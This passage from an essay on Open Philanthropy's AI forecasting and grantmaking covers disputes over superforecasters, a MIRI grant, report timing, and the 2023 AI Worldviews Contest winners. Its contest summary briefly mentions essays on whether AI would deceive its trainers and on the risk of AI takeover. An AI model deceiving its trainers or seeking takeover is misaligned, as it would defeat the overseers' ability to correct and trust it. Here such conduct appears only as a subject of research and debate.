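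One participant looked up the tournament Yudkowsky seemed to mean and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%. They had also been far more sceptical about AI than the funder was. In 2022 they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and that of 2050 to cost $300 million, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given higher figures. Yudkowsky suggested that they might have sensed which kind of disagreement the funder secretly wanted, but someone pointed out that one could tell the opposite story just as easily. He then moved somewhat towards the simpler explanation that the superforecasters were honest and wrong. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt added that forecasts he had commissioned with Open Philanthropy's money had also underestimated AI progress, as had some very good forecasters who specialised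 in AI.

Firmer evidence suggests that worries about reputation affected a grant to MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute. One participant recalled from Open Philanthropy's published account that it could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and chose the lower figure partly for the signal it would send. The same person had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that the funder feared for its own credibility. The grant was made in 2016, four years before Cotra's report, so deference to the report can't explain the decision, but it fits Yudkowsky's view that the funder cared about its image. More money might not have helped much. A commenter on *What just happened* points out that in 2016 MIRI still planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, so a bigger grant would have paid for that.

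Another suspicion was that Open Philanthropy had held back Davidson's report until ChatGPT made its earlier dates respectable, since the report came out about two months after ChatGPT. An engineer on the project replied that the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT was released. Davidson had spent the intervening year collecting feedback and testing the model.

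Nearly all of this evidence is recollection, and much of it comes from people who worked for the funder or received money from it. Nobody named a grant that Open Philanthropy refused because it expected AGI around 2050 rather than 2035. If there was one, it was most likely for public campaigning, where early dates matter more than in technical research. The former CHAI researcher knew nothing about the funder's attitude to public campaigning, and remembered few projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

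### Paying to be corrected

Open Philanthropy did pay for criticism. Its larger reports took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. Carlsmith's reviewers included Soares of MIRI, one of Yudkowsky's closest colleagues, though Yudkowsky later held the report against Open Philanthropy. The reviews gave Open Philanthropy a chance to change its mind, but they don't show that it did. Yudkowsky believed that his own critique of Cotra had roughly no effect.

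The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made a much larger offer in September 2022. It published its own probabilities about AI and promised between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that changed them substantially, in either direction. FTX collapsed that November, before the fund had chosen any winners. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in its place, with $225,000 in prizes, and announced six winners in September 2023.

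The two first prizes were worth $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one for arguing that investors in financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. They reasoned that people who expect to be very rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so interest rates would be high if investors expected such AI, and rates weren't high. Quintin Pope won the other for an essay on takeoff. He argued that humans pulled away from other animals suddenly because they began to pass on what they learned, and that AI training has no similar bottleneck whose removal would cause a sudden jump. Hanson had given much the same answer to the chimpanzee argument in 2008.

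Second prizes of $37,500 went to David Wheaton, who put the chance of AI deceiving its trainers by default below 1%, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the risk of takeover from historical comparisons. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates won the same amount for arguing that low risk is the most likely case when uncertainty is treated properly.

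Yudkowsky complained that all the money had gone to people arguing for later dates or lower risk, and said he could have predicted it. All six winners did argue in that direction. The chance of this was 1 in 64 if each winner was equally likely to argue either way, but higher if most of the entries were sceptical, which seems likely because the judges wanted challenges to a worldview that already took AI risk seriously. One participant on LessWrong also had the impression that staff weren't excited about the entries, and thought Open Philanthropy would never have run the contest if FTX hadn't started one and then collapsed.

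In the comments on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, one reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind. Another worried that the funder seemed to be moving away from treating AI as urgent just as the danger was becoming acute. An organiser replied that the winning entries hadn't moved the judges' views very much and that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, so anyone who took the list of winners as a guide to Open Philanthropy's beliefs would have deferred to a view it didn't hold.
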